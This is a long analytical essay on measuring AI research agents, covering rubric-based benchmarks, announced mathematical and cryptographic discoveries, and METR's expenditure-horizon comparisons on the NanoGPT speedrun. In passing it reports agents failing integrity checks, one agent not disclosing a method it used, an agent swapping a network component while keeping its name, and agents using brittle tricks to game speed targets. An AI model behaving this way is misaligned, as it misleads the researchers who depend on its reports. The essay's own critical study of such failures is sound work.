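Requiring work to meet every condition makes success rare even when the work is good. If an agent had an independent 84% chance of meeting each of 30 conditions, it would meet them all only about once in 190 attempts. Some of the conditions also concern record-keeping, such as saving a dated plan before running the evaluation. Of the 135 submissions, 128 had inadequate files or records, and many respectable human papers might fail on the same grounds. There were no human-written follow-ups for comparison.

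A more lenient rule could ignore the completeness conditions and require every integrity condition and at least 90% of the sufficiency conditions. The published totals imply that at most 10 of the 135 submissions would pass, all from Astra, Opus 5.5 and Sol. Ignoring only the completeness conditions would leave the score at zero, because no submission met every sufficiency condition.

The scientific targets were also hard. Agents missed them in 83 of 135 submissions. Of the other 52, at least 31 failed the integrity check, so a reader could not fully trust their results. Nobody had carried out these projects before, so some targets may be impossible to reach. A careful agent would then fail for reasons unrelated to its ability.

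The grading has its own weaknesses. Claude Opus 5 drafted the rubrics, and the scientists made 112 edits. GPT-6 Astra graded every paper, including its own. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), a later study of the same papers, explains that the grader had to justify each verdict in writing and cite evidence. Astra graded each paper four times, and a condition counted as met only if at least three of the four verdicts agreed. Repeated grading reduces random errors but would not remove a bias toward Astra's own way of working, so Astra's lead is less certain than the poor results of the weaker agents.

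### Requirements from earlier in a project

Researchers often ask an agent to do only the next step in a project, such as repairing a script or adding a table to a paper. *ARE-bench* (Lin, Ren and colleagues, 2026) contains 75 tasks built from real sessions in which researchers had worked with agents. Each task begins in the middle of a session. The agent gets the current request, a summary of earlier decisions that still apply, and the project's files as they were at that moment, including old drafts and failed attempts.

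The summary matters because an agent can carry out the request and still damage the project. In one task, the researcher needed to get a training program working again. Two attempts did so, but one changed how the program labelled its data and calculated its errors. The program no longer followed the method in the reference paper, and the attempt met only 16 of the 20 conditions. In another attempt, the agent replaced the network's main component with a much simpler one but kept the original name.

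Seven agents each attempted every task three times. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent met every condition, an average of about 16 per task. GPT-6.1 Sol succeeded in 66.2% of attempts, Claude Opus 5.5 in 56.9%, and none of the others in more than 40%. To measure the effect of a project's history, Lin and colleagues graded the same work twice for three of the agents. The first grading covered only the current request and general professional standards. The second added requirements from earlier decisions and existing files.

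| Agent | Success on the current request | Success with the project's history |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 69.3% | 40.0% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 69.3% | 31.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 69.8% | 28.4% |

Adding conditions to an all-or-nothing test can only lower the score, so part of the fall is automatic. A comparison with an equal number of ordinary conditions would show how much of the fall is due to the project's history. The differences between the agents are more informative. DeepSeek and Kimi were level on the first grading but 11.6 points apart on the second, so the narrower test missed a difference that would matter to a researcher. However, Lin and colleagues presented these three agents because their first scores were similar, and the effect may be smaller for the strongest agents.

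The results look much better with partial credit. GPT-6.1 Sol met 92.7% of the conditions on average, and in 47 of its 76 failed attempts it missed only one or two. Its failures were concentrated in certain tasks, so it completed 66.2% of tasks without a fault, rather than the roughly 30% expected if failures were spread evenly and independently. Both the average and the completion rate are therefore needed. Hong, Burnham and Bye's *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026) tested agents on Epoch AI's own work, and the two leading models scored 65% on average. Readers can't tell from that average alone whether most of the tasks were nearly right or two thirds were perfect.

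Agents did better at engineering than at planning here too. Averaged over the seven agents, they met all the coding conditions in 71% of attempts at tasks that had them, compared with 59% for research design and 57% for running experiments. The rate was highest for setting up data and software, at 86%, but tasks with setup conditions had only about two each, which makes it easier to meet them all. Coding and design had nearly the same number of conditions per task, between six and seven, so the number of conditions doesn't explain the gap between them.

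The choice of grader also affects an all-or-nothing score. When two other language models graded a sample of the work, they agreed on 93% of verdicts, but one passed 82% of the conditions and the other 88%. That difference can become much larger when a single failed condition fails the whole task, though the ranking of the agents hardly changed. Lin and colleagues have not yet compared the verdicts with those of independent human graders.

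### Newer models and human experts

These results go out of date quickly, and the models in the main shadow evaluations and the first round of InnovationEval already have successors. *Into the Unknown* found that newer models failed far fewer integrity conditions. The failure rate fell from 40.5% for Opus 5 to 9.6% for Opus 5.5, and from 11.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 2.2% for GPT-6 Astra. Failures on the other conditions fell proportionally less, from 33% to 20% for the Opus models and from 25% to 16% for the GPT models. The agents are improving faster at reporting their work accurately than at doing everything the scientists asked for. The progress in accurate reporting may not carry over to every setting, since Astra was also the agent that did not disclose its use of SDPO.

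None of the four main evaluations compared the agents with other researchers working under the same limits. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) did recruit 24 human experts for eight open-ended AI research problems. The person or model under test designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while a fixed coding agent carried them out. Opus 5.5 did better than the best expert attempts and reached the same score with less than half the computing time, although the 95% confidence interval for the reduction runs from a factor of 1.15 to 4.37.

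TasteVal scored participants' progress on a fixed problem, so it did not test whether they could choose a worthwhile question. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, examined both study design and the choice of question in political economy, using the published work of a leading political scientist as the standard. The newest models designed better studies than the published ones but mostly failed to come up with better questions.

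## Announced discoveries as evidence

Developers choose which discoveries to announce after seeing what worked, whereas a benchmark's problems are set before the agent starts. An announced discovery is similar to a medical case report, which can establish that a treatment worked for one patient but not how often it works. The main discoveries of 2026 are real results, and some are historic. How much they reveal about the systems that produced them depends on the number of attempts, the money spent, the help people gave and the unannounced failures.

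### Ten thousand agents on Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. One of the Clay Mathematics Institute's $1 million Millennium Prize problems is whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) proved that it can. Under a smooth outside force, which the official problem allows, a vortex can shrink while its speed grows without limit in a finite time. Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof, confirmed the result.

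The search began on September 1 with groups of agents working on all the open Millennium problems and a few others. On Navier–Stokes, some groups tried to prove that flows always stay smooth, and others tried to prove the opposite. Meanwhile, nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to solve a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. OpenAI's researchers then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes, showed them the Euler solution and passed the most useful ideas between groups. A group of about 10,000 agents had the proof 88 hours after the search began.

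Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that company executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars". The agents wrote about 300 billion tokens across all the problems, which Willison estimates would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. About 130 billion of those tokens were for Navier–Stokes, or $6.5 million at the same price. The smaller figure leaves out the work on the other problems, which anyone who wanted to solve a Millennium problem would also have paid for unless they knew in advance which one the agents would solve.

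The researchers steered the search, but OpenAI says the ideas they passed on came from the agents. Outsiders dispute part of the credit. OpenAI started after hearing a rumour that two Millennium problems had been solved, which it later connected to work by Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. According to Scientific American, Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had learned of the pair's progress on the Euler equations and adopted their method. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI denied this and said the company's model had solved its Euler problem by a totally different method, although the Navier–Stokes proof did follow a method similar to the pair's. OpenAI says neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before it was released, but it can't rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models.

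Even the rumour was useful, because it gave OpenAI reason to think that an available method would solve the problem. Mathematicians can spend years on a problem without knowing that. This affects how much the system achieved without help, though not whether the proof is correct.

### One researcher and a signature scheme

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a way of proving who sent a message, designed to withstand quantum computers. It was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two years of expert review. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* announced an attack that halves its effective key size. For the smallest version, the attack reduces the expected work of recovering a key from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger keys remain impractical to break.

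Claude Mythos Preview found, developed and verified the attack in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000 in model usage. It worked with one researcher, who mostly gave advice on project management, such as how to keep track of ideas. The researcher had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in lattices, the mathematical structures on which HAWK depends. Several copies of the model worked together. One rejected the key idea as infeasible before another found a way to exploit it, so a second search could easily have missed it.

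A second project, which also cost about $100,000, had a weaker result against AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Mythos found an attack 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier ones, but it works only on a version with 7 of the cipher's 10 rounds and needs an impossible amount of data. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), an outside commentary, judges the two results to be very different in quality. On similar budgets, the same model found a serious weakness in a proposed standard in one project and made an incremental advance in the other.

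The AES attack was also much harder to check than the HAWK attack, which anyone can run from start to finish to see whether it recovers a key. Nobody can run the AES attack, and two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. The $100,000 does not include the several hundred hours that Anthropic's staff spent learning the necessary cryptography, validating the claim and preparing the paper.

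Anthropic published some of its failures. In the first AES runs, Mythos found no improvement and wrote that there was "nothing easy to find". The researcher told it to look for genuinely new ideas and later refused to let it switch to another cipher, and Mythos then found the attack. If Anthropic had stopped after the first runs, it would have concluded that the model could not find one. Anthropic also describes several later results, including gains of less than tenfold against the hash function SHA-1. But it presents the attacks on HAWK and AES as its strongest so far and does not report how many schemes Mythos tried without finding anything.

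### A conjecture proved on the third day

In 2009, Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis considered polynomials whose inputs are bits and whose values lie between 0 and 1. They conjectured that if such a polynomial has low degree and its value varies appreciably, at least one bit must noticeably influence that value, however many bits there are.

The conjecture matters for quantum computing because of an earlier theorem, which shows that if a quantum computer reads its input T times, its probability of answering "yes" is a polynomial of degree at most 2T. An ordinary computer can then imitate it by repeatedly reading the most influential remaining bit until none matters much. At that point the polynomial is nearly constant, and its value gives the answer. If the conjecture is true, this takes few enough steps that a quantum computer has no exponential advantage on yes-or-no questions about random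 data.

*A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) announced a result from the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI). PSI's research system, running a non-public Anthropic model, had a complete proof during the third day of a run. Lean's proof checker accepted the proof, and four specialists who had proved a special case in August went through it and wrote an exposition. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) gives these two checks as his reasons for believing the result. Such checks are useful because an earlier attempted solution, which he blogged about in 2019, turned out to be wrong.

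Three days is very short for a problem that had been open for 17 years. But the cost can't be inferred from the duration, because a run can use one agent or thousands. Aaronson also does not know how much PSI's own software contributed beyond the model. Another laboratory with access to the same model therefore can't tell whether it could have done the same.

A month earlier, OpenAI had released hundreds of mathematical results, and Aaronson was surprised that his conjecture was not among them. "Surely they tried it," he wrote, and he wondered whether it was really so much harder than the problems OpenAI had solved. Outsiders who see only the successes can't tell whether OpenAI's model tried the conjecture and failed or never tried it. A failed attempt would be useful evidence about both the model and the problem, but the conjecture's absence from the results means nothing if there was no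 attempt.

### Success rates and prices

Calculating a success rate requires knowing how many problems were attempted. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented "a selection of ten results" on long-standing open problems. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi quotes the company's estimate that the tokens needed to find the solutions would cost roughly $2,000, or about $200 per problem. This estimate covers only the successes, and including failed attempts would raise the cost per solution.

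The October release allows a rough estimate of the model's success rate. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, counts 372 results, and The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026) reports that the model attempted about 4,000 research problems. If each result corresponds to one of those problems, the success rate was about 9%. The two numbers may not match exactly, because one paper can settle several problems or only part of one. According to Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent, so the 9% is closer to what a user could expect from one ordinary attempt than anything in the Navier–Stokes announcement.

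A 9% success rate on research problems would have seemed extraordinary a year earlier. It also means a mathematician with a similar problem should expect the model to fail about 91% of the time. A list of the failed problems would be more useful than the rate because it would show which kinds of mathematics are still hard for the model.

Some reports on mathematics cover a whole set of problems. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, by Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and Wagner, describes AlphaEvolve's results on 67 problems, and Tsoukalas and colleagues describe results on a set of problems in formal proof search.

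A set of problems is more convincing when outsiders choose it. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* presented a model's attempts at all ten problems in First Proof, a challenge written by leading mathematicians, so OpenAI could not choose problems that suited its model. Ten problems give only a rough estimate of the success rate, though. If five of the ten proofs were correct, the 95% confidence interval would run from 19% to 81%.

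The most precise figures come from theoretical physics. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra 50 unpublished research calculations, most of which would take a world expert about a day or less. The model got 49 right, at an average cost of under $3 per calculation. The confidence interval for its success rate runs from 89% to nearly 100%. Several answers first marked wrong turned out to be correct, because the model had found errors in the human solutions. A physicist can use these figures to decide whether to hand over a calculation to the model.

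However, these calculations were well defined, and people could work out each answer. A rate applies only to problems like those it was measured on, so the 98% does not carry over to open problems, nor the 9% in mathematics to routine calculations.

### What one success proves

A single verified success refutes the claim that AI systems cannot do a thing of that kind. Before September 2026, someone could reasonably have argued that language models would never solve a Millennium problem. One proof is enough to refute that claim, however many other problems the models fail to solve.

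A success also establishes a lower bound on what a system can do with a given model, budget and amount of human help. 10,000 agents and a team of researchers produced the Navier–Stokes proof with millions of dollars, so it doesn't establish what one agent can do overnight.

Measurement noise cannot explain these results, because Lean checks proofs exactly. Selection is a more serious problem, because even a weak system will probably solve something if it tries enough problems. A system that solves only 1% of open problems has a 99.3% chance of solving at least one if it tries 500. An announced discovery is therefore almost no evidence of which of two systems is better.

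Selecting successes from many failures is less of a concern with famous problems because there are so few of them. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* notes that six Millennium problems remained when OpenAI found its proof, so OpenAI could not have picked Navier–Stokes from hundreds of equally famous failures. Aaronson describes his conjecture as one of the last open problems in its area that everyone considered centrally important. These two successes are therefore stronger evidence of high ability than a solution to an obscure problem would be.

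Announced discoveries are still poor evidence of a success rate. If the six Millennium problems were equally hard, one success in six would give a confidence interval for that rate from 0.4% to 64%. This calculation also assumes that the agents made a full attempt at all six, but OpenAI took agents off the others to concentrate on Navier–Stokes.

The range of problems that agents could solve is just as uncertain. Proofs and attacks on ciphers suit agents well because the agents can check their own progress, by computation or in Lean. In Lee and colleagues' follow-up projects, where much of the work had no such check, no submission met all the conditions. Those agents used less powerful models than the one that solved Navier–Stokes, so the comparison does not show how much the missing checks mattered. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a system that can produce a historic proof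 can also carry out an ordinary research project.

### Solving problems and understanding them

*A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), published three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, contains a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. The medallists accept that AI can solve major open problems in many fields. They object to using such problems as a benchmark, because solving them is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. In the past, a solution to a famous problem was a sure sign of new ideas, which mathematicians then discussed and simplified until students could learn them. The medallists fear that many hurried solutions, without proper explanations or credit to earlier work, will damage this process.

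Their argument also applies to measuring capability. A person who solved a famous problem nearly always understood the solution and could explain it, so the solution was evidence of all three abilities. An AI system may need a separate test for each.

Two of the 2026 proofs each count as one solved problem, but they differ greatly in how easily people can understand them. OpenAI's October release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about which problems are hard to solve even approximately. The proof has a Lean certificate, but Aaronson reports that the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, found the paper impossible to read without AI help. Human specialists wrote a clear exposition of the Aaronson–Ambainis proof within days of its announcement.

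Not all leading mathematicians agree that understanding is the primary goal of mathematics. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026) describes a spectrum from mathematicians who solve problems in order to understand to those who seek understanding in order to solve problems, and he does not want to call either attitude wrong. For those who care most about solutions, a solved problem is much closer to the goal. Gowers still agrees that the field faces a crisis.

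Others object to the declaration more strongly. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind argues that mathematicians already rely on theorems they have not fully digested, and that standards of understanding have always changed. He thinks that if famous problems turn out to be easy for machines, that is itself a discovery. In the same article, Levent Doğan points out that universities and journals spent decades rewarding the number of results, and finds it strange to blame machines for producing them efficiently. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), András Juhász wants to preserve people's ability to understand mathematics, but does not want to keep problems unsolved just to protect a familiar way of working.

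These replies weaken the case against using AI to solve famous problems more than they weaken the point about measurement. Even if every solution is welcome, counting solutions doesn't measure how much people can learn from them. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, proposes giving new and compelling explanations the kind of academic credit that proofs of open problems have received. However, judging an explanation takes an expert's time, and experts will sometimes disagree, whereas Lean can check a proof without either problem.

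## Comparing agents with human researchers at equal cost

Whether $100,000 is a good price for a discovery depends on how much people would have needed to spend to make it. Comparing agents and people at a single budget can mislead, because agents often improve quickly and then level off. An agent can test several changes to a program while a person is still reading the code, but if it stops finding improvements on the second day, the person may overtake it. A comparison therefore needs a curve for each side showing the best result so far against cost.

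### RE-Bench and the division of time

METR's RE-Bench (2024), an early comparison of this kind, gave human experts and AI agents the same seven machine-learning engineering tasks under the same conditions. It normalized scores so that the starting solution got 0 and a strong reference solution got 1. Agents scored higher when each side had 2 hours in total per task, but humans scored higher when each had 32.

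Those hours could be spread over separate attempts, with only the best one counting, so the division of time matters here as it did in Oved and colleagues' runs. Suppose an agent averages 0.20 after half an hour, 0.35 after two hours and 0.45 after eight, and its attempts vary around each average with a standard deviation of 0.20. If the scores are normally distributed, the expected best scores are:

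| Length of each attempt | 8 hours in total | 32 hours in total |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 0.55 (16 attempts) | 0.67 (64 attempts) |
| 2 hours | 0.56 (4 attempts) | 0.70 (16 attempts) |
| 8 hours | 0.45 (1 attempt) | 0.66 (4 attempts) |

With 8 hours in total, human experts who scored 0.50 would beat this agent if it made one long attempt but lose to it if it made several short ones. How the time is divided can also change the result for people. Four 8-hour attempts by different experts take 32 hours in total, but one expert working for 32 hours might do better or worse than the best of the four.

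Current models have nearly saturated the benchmark, at least as a pass-or-fail test. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* gives success rates from the logs METR used to calculate its time horizon, a measure of how long a task agents can complete. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 97% of the time, compared with 62% for Opus 4.5 and 45% for Sonnet 4.5. This leaves almost no room to measure improvement in newer models, and it doesn't show whether people would still overtake agents at larger budgets. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

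### Why a second run adds little

If an agent beats a person for $1,000, it is natural to expect two runs to beat two people. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, explain why this can fail. They compare possible improvements to apples on a tree. A robot picks the low apples quickly but can't reach the high ones, while a person can reach them all. The share of apples left on the tree is

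λe^(−r_H·x_H − r_A·x_A) + (1 − λ)e^(−r_H·x_H),

where λ is the share within the agent's reach, x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on people and agents, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which they find apples.

Suppose 30% of the improvements are within the agent's reach, r_A is 1 per $1,000, and r_H is 0.1 per $1,000. For $1,000, the agent finds 19% of all the improvements and people find 9.5%. For $5,000, the agent finds 29.8% and people find 39%. For $10,000, the agent finds just under 30% and people find 63%.

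An agent's measured ability therefore depends on who has already worked on the problem. Human work leaves some improvements that the agent can find, but another agent may have already found nearly all of them. The model doesn't account for the possibility that a human discovery brings new improvements within the agent's reach and makes later runs more productive. Its estimates are also very rough. Cunningham and Shetty put the improvements that agents could find on well-optimized problems in March 2026 at about a week of professional work in one passage and about a month in another.

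### Two years of the NanoGPT speedrun

Estimating these curves requires a problem with a long record of human progress. METR chose the NanoGPT speedrun, the model-training contest that Prime Intellect also used. Its main track ranks entries by training time on eight H100 GPUs. In April 2026, a METR study examined the first 77 records, in which 36 contributors had cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up.

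With help from Claude Code, the study classified each record by the depth of its idea:

| Depth | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Breakthrough | new research that others adopt widely | Muon, a new optimizer |
| Deep | a novel idea, or a surprising use of one from another field | adding information about pairs of neighbouring tokens at each layer |
| Moderate | an adaptation that takes expertise | changing the batch size in three phases |
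| Shallow | a library upgrade or a changed setting | a newer version of PyTorch |

Shallow and moderate changes together produced a 21-fold speed-up, and deeper ideas accounted for the remaining factor of about 1.5. But the deeper ideas may matter more in other settings. Muon, for example, cut the training time by 21%, and developers later used it to train Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model.

The study also recorded where each idea came from. Ideas taken directly from a paper or library gave a 6.7-fold speedup, adapted ideas gave 3.0-fold, and ideas invented in the speedrun gave 1.6-fold. The first 20 records mostly came from catching up with published research, and only one was an invention, compared with a third of the later records. An agent that starts from a recent record therefore faces a harder problem than the 31-fold total suggests.

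Four records credit an AI agent alongside a person. METR rated all four as shallow or moderate, and none as invented. One agent replaced slow Python loops with faster library calls, for a gain of about 1.2%. Another agent, Station, found that compiled code had been silently ignoring a setting, a bug people had missed for months.

Four records are too few to show that agents have shallower ideas than people. If a third of recent records are inventions, four records picked at random would include no inventions about 20% of the time. The list of records also omits failed attempts by both people and agents, and the agents' developers did not disclose how much computing they used or how closely people directed the work. The agents may also have met the relevant ideas in their training data, though knowing an idea is not always enough. Zhao et al. (2025) found in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning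 Benchmark* that leading models struggled to reproduce existing speedrun records even with detailed hints.

### What a 1% speed-up costs people

In July 2026, METR used the speedrun to introduce the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and human researchers achieve the same improvement from the same starting point. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* explains that the agent is better value below that budget and people above it.

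To estimate the human curve, METR interviewed two of the most active contributors about six of their records. These had taken about 142 hours and cut the training time by 9.8%, or about 14 hours for each 1%. Most of that time went on ideas that failed. METR then had Opus 4.6 estimate the work behind every record from its code and the surrounding discussion, which gave 10 hours for each 1%. On the six records from the interviews, the model's estimates were 37% lower than the contributors' own, so METR multiplied the model's figures by 1.58. This gave about 16 hours for each 1%, or $2,400 at $150 an hour, which METR rounded to $2,500.

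METR describes this figure as very rough. The correction is based on six records, and its 95% confidence interval, from 1.07 to 2.62, corresponds to a cost between about $1,600 and $3,900. The figure also leaves out the work of people whose ideas never set a record, and much of the thinking behind the ideas that did. One contributor estimated about 500 hours of background thinking and discussion over a year, while METR's estimate for all the records is only 1,650 hours, or about $250,000. Including such work would raise the estimated cost of human research and every agent's expenditure horizon.

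The cost of each 1% improvement stayed surprisingly steady as the training time fell from 3 minutes to 1.5, so METR drew the human curve as a straight line. Earlier progress had been much cheaper, at about $200 for each 1%, because contributors were mostly importing known techniques that others had already paid to develop.

### Six agents with $10,000 each

METR then ran six models as autonomous agents, starting from record 78, which trains the target model in about 86 seconds. Each agent could spend up to $10,000 over five days on model calls and experiments, with 32 H100 GPUs available. METR retimed every claimed improvement at least 40 times to account for random variation.

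The apparent progress of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR did this, so their expenditure horizons were $0. The other four models made real improvements, with horizons from $600 to $3,300. Opus 4.8 did best, with a speed-up of about 1.5% and a horizon of $3,300. GPT-5.5 had a speed-up of about 1% and a horizon of $2,300. At the estimated human rate, $10,000 would have bought a 4% speed-up.

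Some of the agents' gains would not have counted in the speedrun. Its maintainer judged about 70% of the ideas acceptable, but these accounted for only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50% of GPT-5.5's. The maintainer rejected brittle tricks, such as stopping training as soon as the loss first reached the target. Counting only the acceptable gains would limit the horizons to about $2,250 for Opus 4.8 and $1,250 for GPT-5.5. The maintainer called GPT-5.5's faster way of loading data the "coolest one" and most of the other changes "fiddling with knobs".

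The agents were wasteful with experiments, which took 70% to 90% of the money in most runs. By contrast, one interviewed contributor spent about $3,000 on computing for 18 records and said that ideas were the bottleneck. METR left such computing costs out of the human curve because they were small. A better setup could make the agents much cheaper to run, but METR expects it would have little effect on their horizons. An example with two simple curves shows why.

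### A worked example

Suppose people improve a program by 1% for every $2,500. An agent can find at most 2% and gets there quickly, so that after x dollars its improvement is

2 × (1 − e^(−x/1,000)) percent.

| Spending | People | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| $500 | 0.20% | 0.79% |
| $1,000 | 0.40% | 1.26% |
| $2,000 | 0.80% | 1.73% |
| $5,000 | 2.00% | 1.99% |
| $10,000 | 4.00% | 2.00% |

The curves cross at $4,965, which is the agent's expenditure horizon. But someone with $5,000 should not spend it all on the agent, because beyond about $1,610 its curve is flatter than the human line and further money yields more if spent on people. At $1,610 the agent has achieved a 1.6% improvement, which would have cost $4,000 in human work, a saving of about $2,390. With a budget of $10,000, spending $1,610 on the agent and the rest on people gives an improvement of about 5%, compared with 4% from people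 alone and 2% from the agent alone.

If the agent's costs fall by half, its horizon rises only from $4,965 to $5,000, because people need $5,000 to match the agent's maximum of 2% regardless of what the agent spends to reach it. The amount saved rises much more, from about $2,390 to $3,350. So the horizon is a good measure of how far an agent can go, but not of how much money it saves.

Prices matter more if the agent's curve keeps rising. In METR's test, the newer models gained roughly the same amount with each doubling of spending, up to several thousand dollars. If an agent gained 0.3% with each doubling beyond $100, its curve would cross the human line at about $4,000, and halving its costs would move the crossing to about $5,000.

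### How much the human estimate matters

METR recalculated the horizons of the two leading models with other values for the cost of human progress:

| Human cost of a 1% speed-up | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

Raising the human cost from $1,000 to $2,500 makes Opus 4.8's horizon 27 times as long. It also moves Opus 4.8 ahead of GPT-5.5, which leads slightly in the first row. The $14,400 is more than the agent's whole budget, so that figure depends on what the agent would have done with more money.

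METR argues that the choice of human rate matters less for comparing models than for judging a single model. This is reasonable when one model is ahead at every budget, but the table shows that the argument can fail when two models are close. The improvement at a few fixed budgets, such as 1.5% for $10,000, doesn't depend on the human estimate and is worth reporting alongside the horizon.

### Newer models on a related track

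The Decoder points out that METR's test did not include Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5. All three took part in Prime Intellect's runs on the optimizer track, which counts training steps instead of time. The agents had no internet access and started from a recipe that needed 3,290 steps, while the best human claim stood at 2,600. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* gives their results after 24 hours and at the end, shown here as shares of the 690-step gap:

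| Model | Gap closed after 24 hours | Gap closed at the end | Length of run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 41% | 82% | 8.7 days |
| Opus 5 | 36% | 54% | 2.9 days |
| Opus 4.8 | 16% | 39% | 3.0 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19% | 36% | 6.1 days |
| GPT-5.5 | 8% | 8% | 1.1 days |

Fable 5 closed as much of the gap in its first day as in the following week, so its returns diminished but it was still finding substantial improvements after the first day. Prime Intellect reports that in one late experiment, Fable 5 revisited an earlier idea and saved 31 steps. It also tested pairs of changes that hurt separately but helped together.

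The final column makes the ranking hard to interpret, because some models ran much longer than others. After 24 hours, Fable 5 led Opus 5 by only 35 steps, less than the typical difference of about 54 between two runs of the same model. For most models, Prime Intellect also started at least three runs and continued only the most promising, so the table shows a selected run. The gap between Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 is too large for these factors to explain. METR's horizons from July therefore probably understate what the newest models can do.

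These results can't be turned into expenditure horizons because nobody has estimated what the human record on this track cost. Fable 5's run cut the number of steps by 17% using about 1,670 GPU-hours, which would cost about $5,000 at $3 an hour, excluding the cost of the model itself. The same progress would cost people about $43,000 if each 1% took $2,500, or about $3,400 at the $200 per 1% that METR estimated for the speedrun's early period. The lower figure may be fairer, since the ingredients of the winning recipes all resembled published methods.

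Agents did much worse on Intology's NanoGPT-Bench. According to Prime Intellect, they had about 2.7 days on eight H100 GPUs without internet access and recovered less than 10% of five months of human progress. Differences in models, starting points and tracks could all contribute to the contrast with Fable 5's 82%.

### A public and heavily optimized task

It is hard to choose a starting point when testing agents on a public contest. METR first started them from a November 2024 record and found that newer models could name later records and apply them from memory. Starting from record 78 avoided this, since none of the models showed knowledge of later records. But record 78 already included improvements by other agents, which may have left fewer easy ones to find. AI companies may also have trained their models on the speedrun, and OpenAI and Anthropic have not disclosed whether they did.

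Access to other people's work can greatly change an agent's results. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), agents built on GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 could read new human submissions on the optimizer track while they worked. After about 10,000 training runs and 14,000 GPU-hours, the Opus agent reached 2,930 steps, beating the human record at the time, 2,990. When Prime Intellect required every idea to be new, neither agent improved on the baseline.

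People also intervened about 100 times, mostly to check on progress but sometimes to correct the agents' course. In one important intervention, they explained that the agents should keep improving on each new record and not stop once they had beaten the original target. The GPU-hours don't include the researchers' time or what it took to produce the human ideas.

### People working with agents

The expenditure horizon compares people working alone with agents working alone, although most researchers now work with agents. A person and an agent working together could do better than either alone if the agent made the routine improvements and the person worked on the harder ideas. They could also do worse if checking the agent's work took too long. METR found in an earlier experiment that AI tools slowed experienced programmers down.

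*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (METR, 2026) reports a later pilot experiment that randomly assigned people to use either Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 on the same task, making a script for fine-tuning a model run faster. Each person had eight hours of active working time. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they worked 1.8 times as fast.

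Random assignment makes this stronger evidence than researchers' own impressions of how much AI helps them. But both groups had an AI model, so the experiment doesn't measure the speedup over working without one. It also compares only hours of human work, which are part of the cost. A model that halves the hours could still be more expensive if it uses enough tokens and GPU time.

*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some AI researchers were using up to $23,000 worth of coding agents a day. At METR's rate of $150 an hour, that would pay for 153 hours of human work. Research won't necessarily get cheaper as token prices fall, because researchers may run more agents for longer.

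Evidence from across Anthropic suggests that AI speeds up research more than the small horizons on NanoGPT would imply. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated the size of this speedup. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times, and AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration. Outsiders cannot check the estimate closely because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The estimate is compatible with the NanoGPT results, since agents that find only small improvements by themselves can still save researchers a great deal of time.

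### From a small model to frontier research

The NanoGPT model has 124 million parameters, and a full training run takes less than two minutes. For the largest models, testing whether a change to pre-training works at full scale can cost millions of dollars in computing. Trying hundreds of variants would be far too expensive there, and choosing a few good experiments would matter more than writing code quickly. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants in its METR run, largely different combinations of the same few settings.

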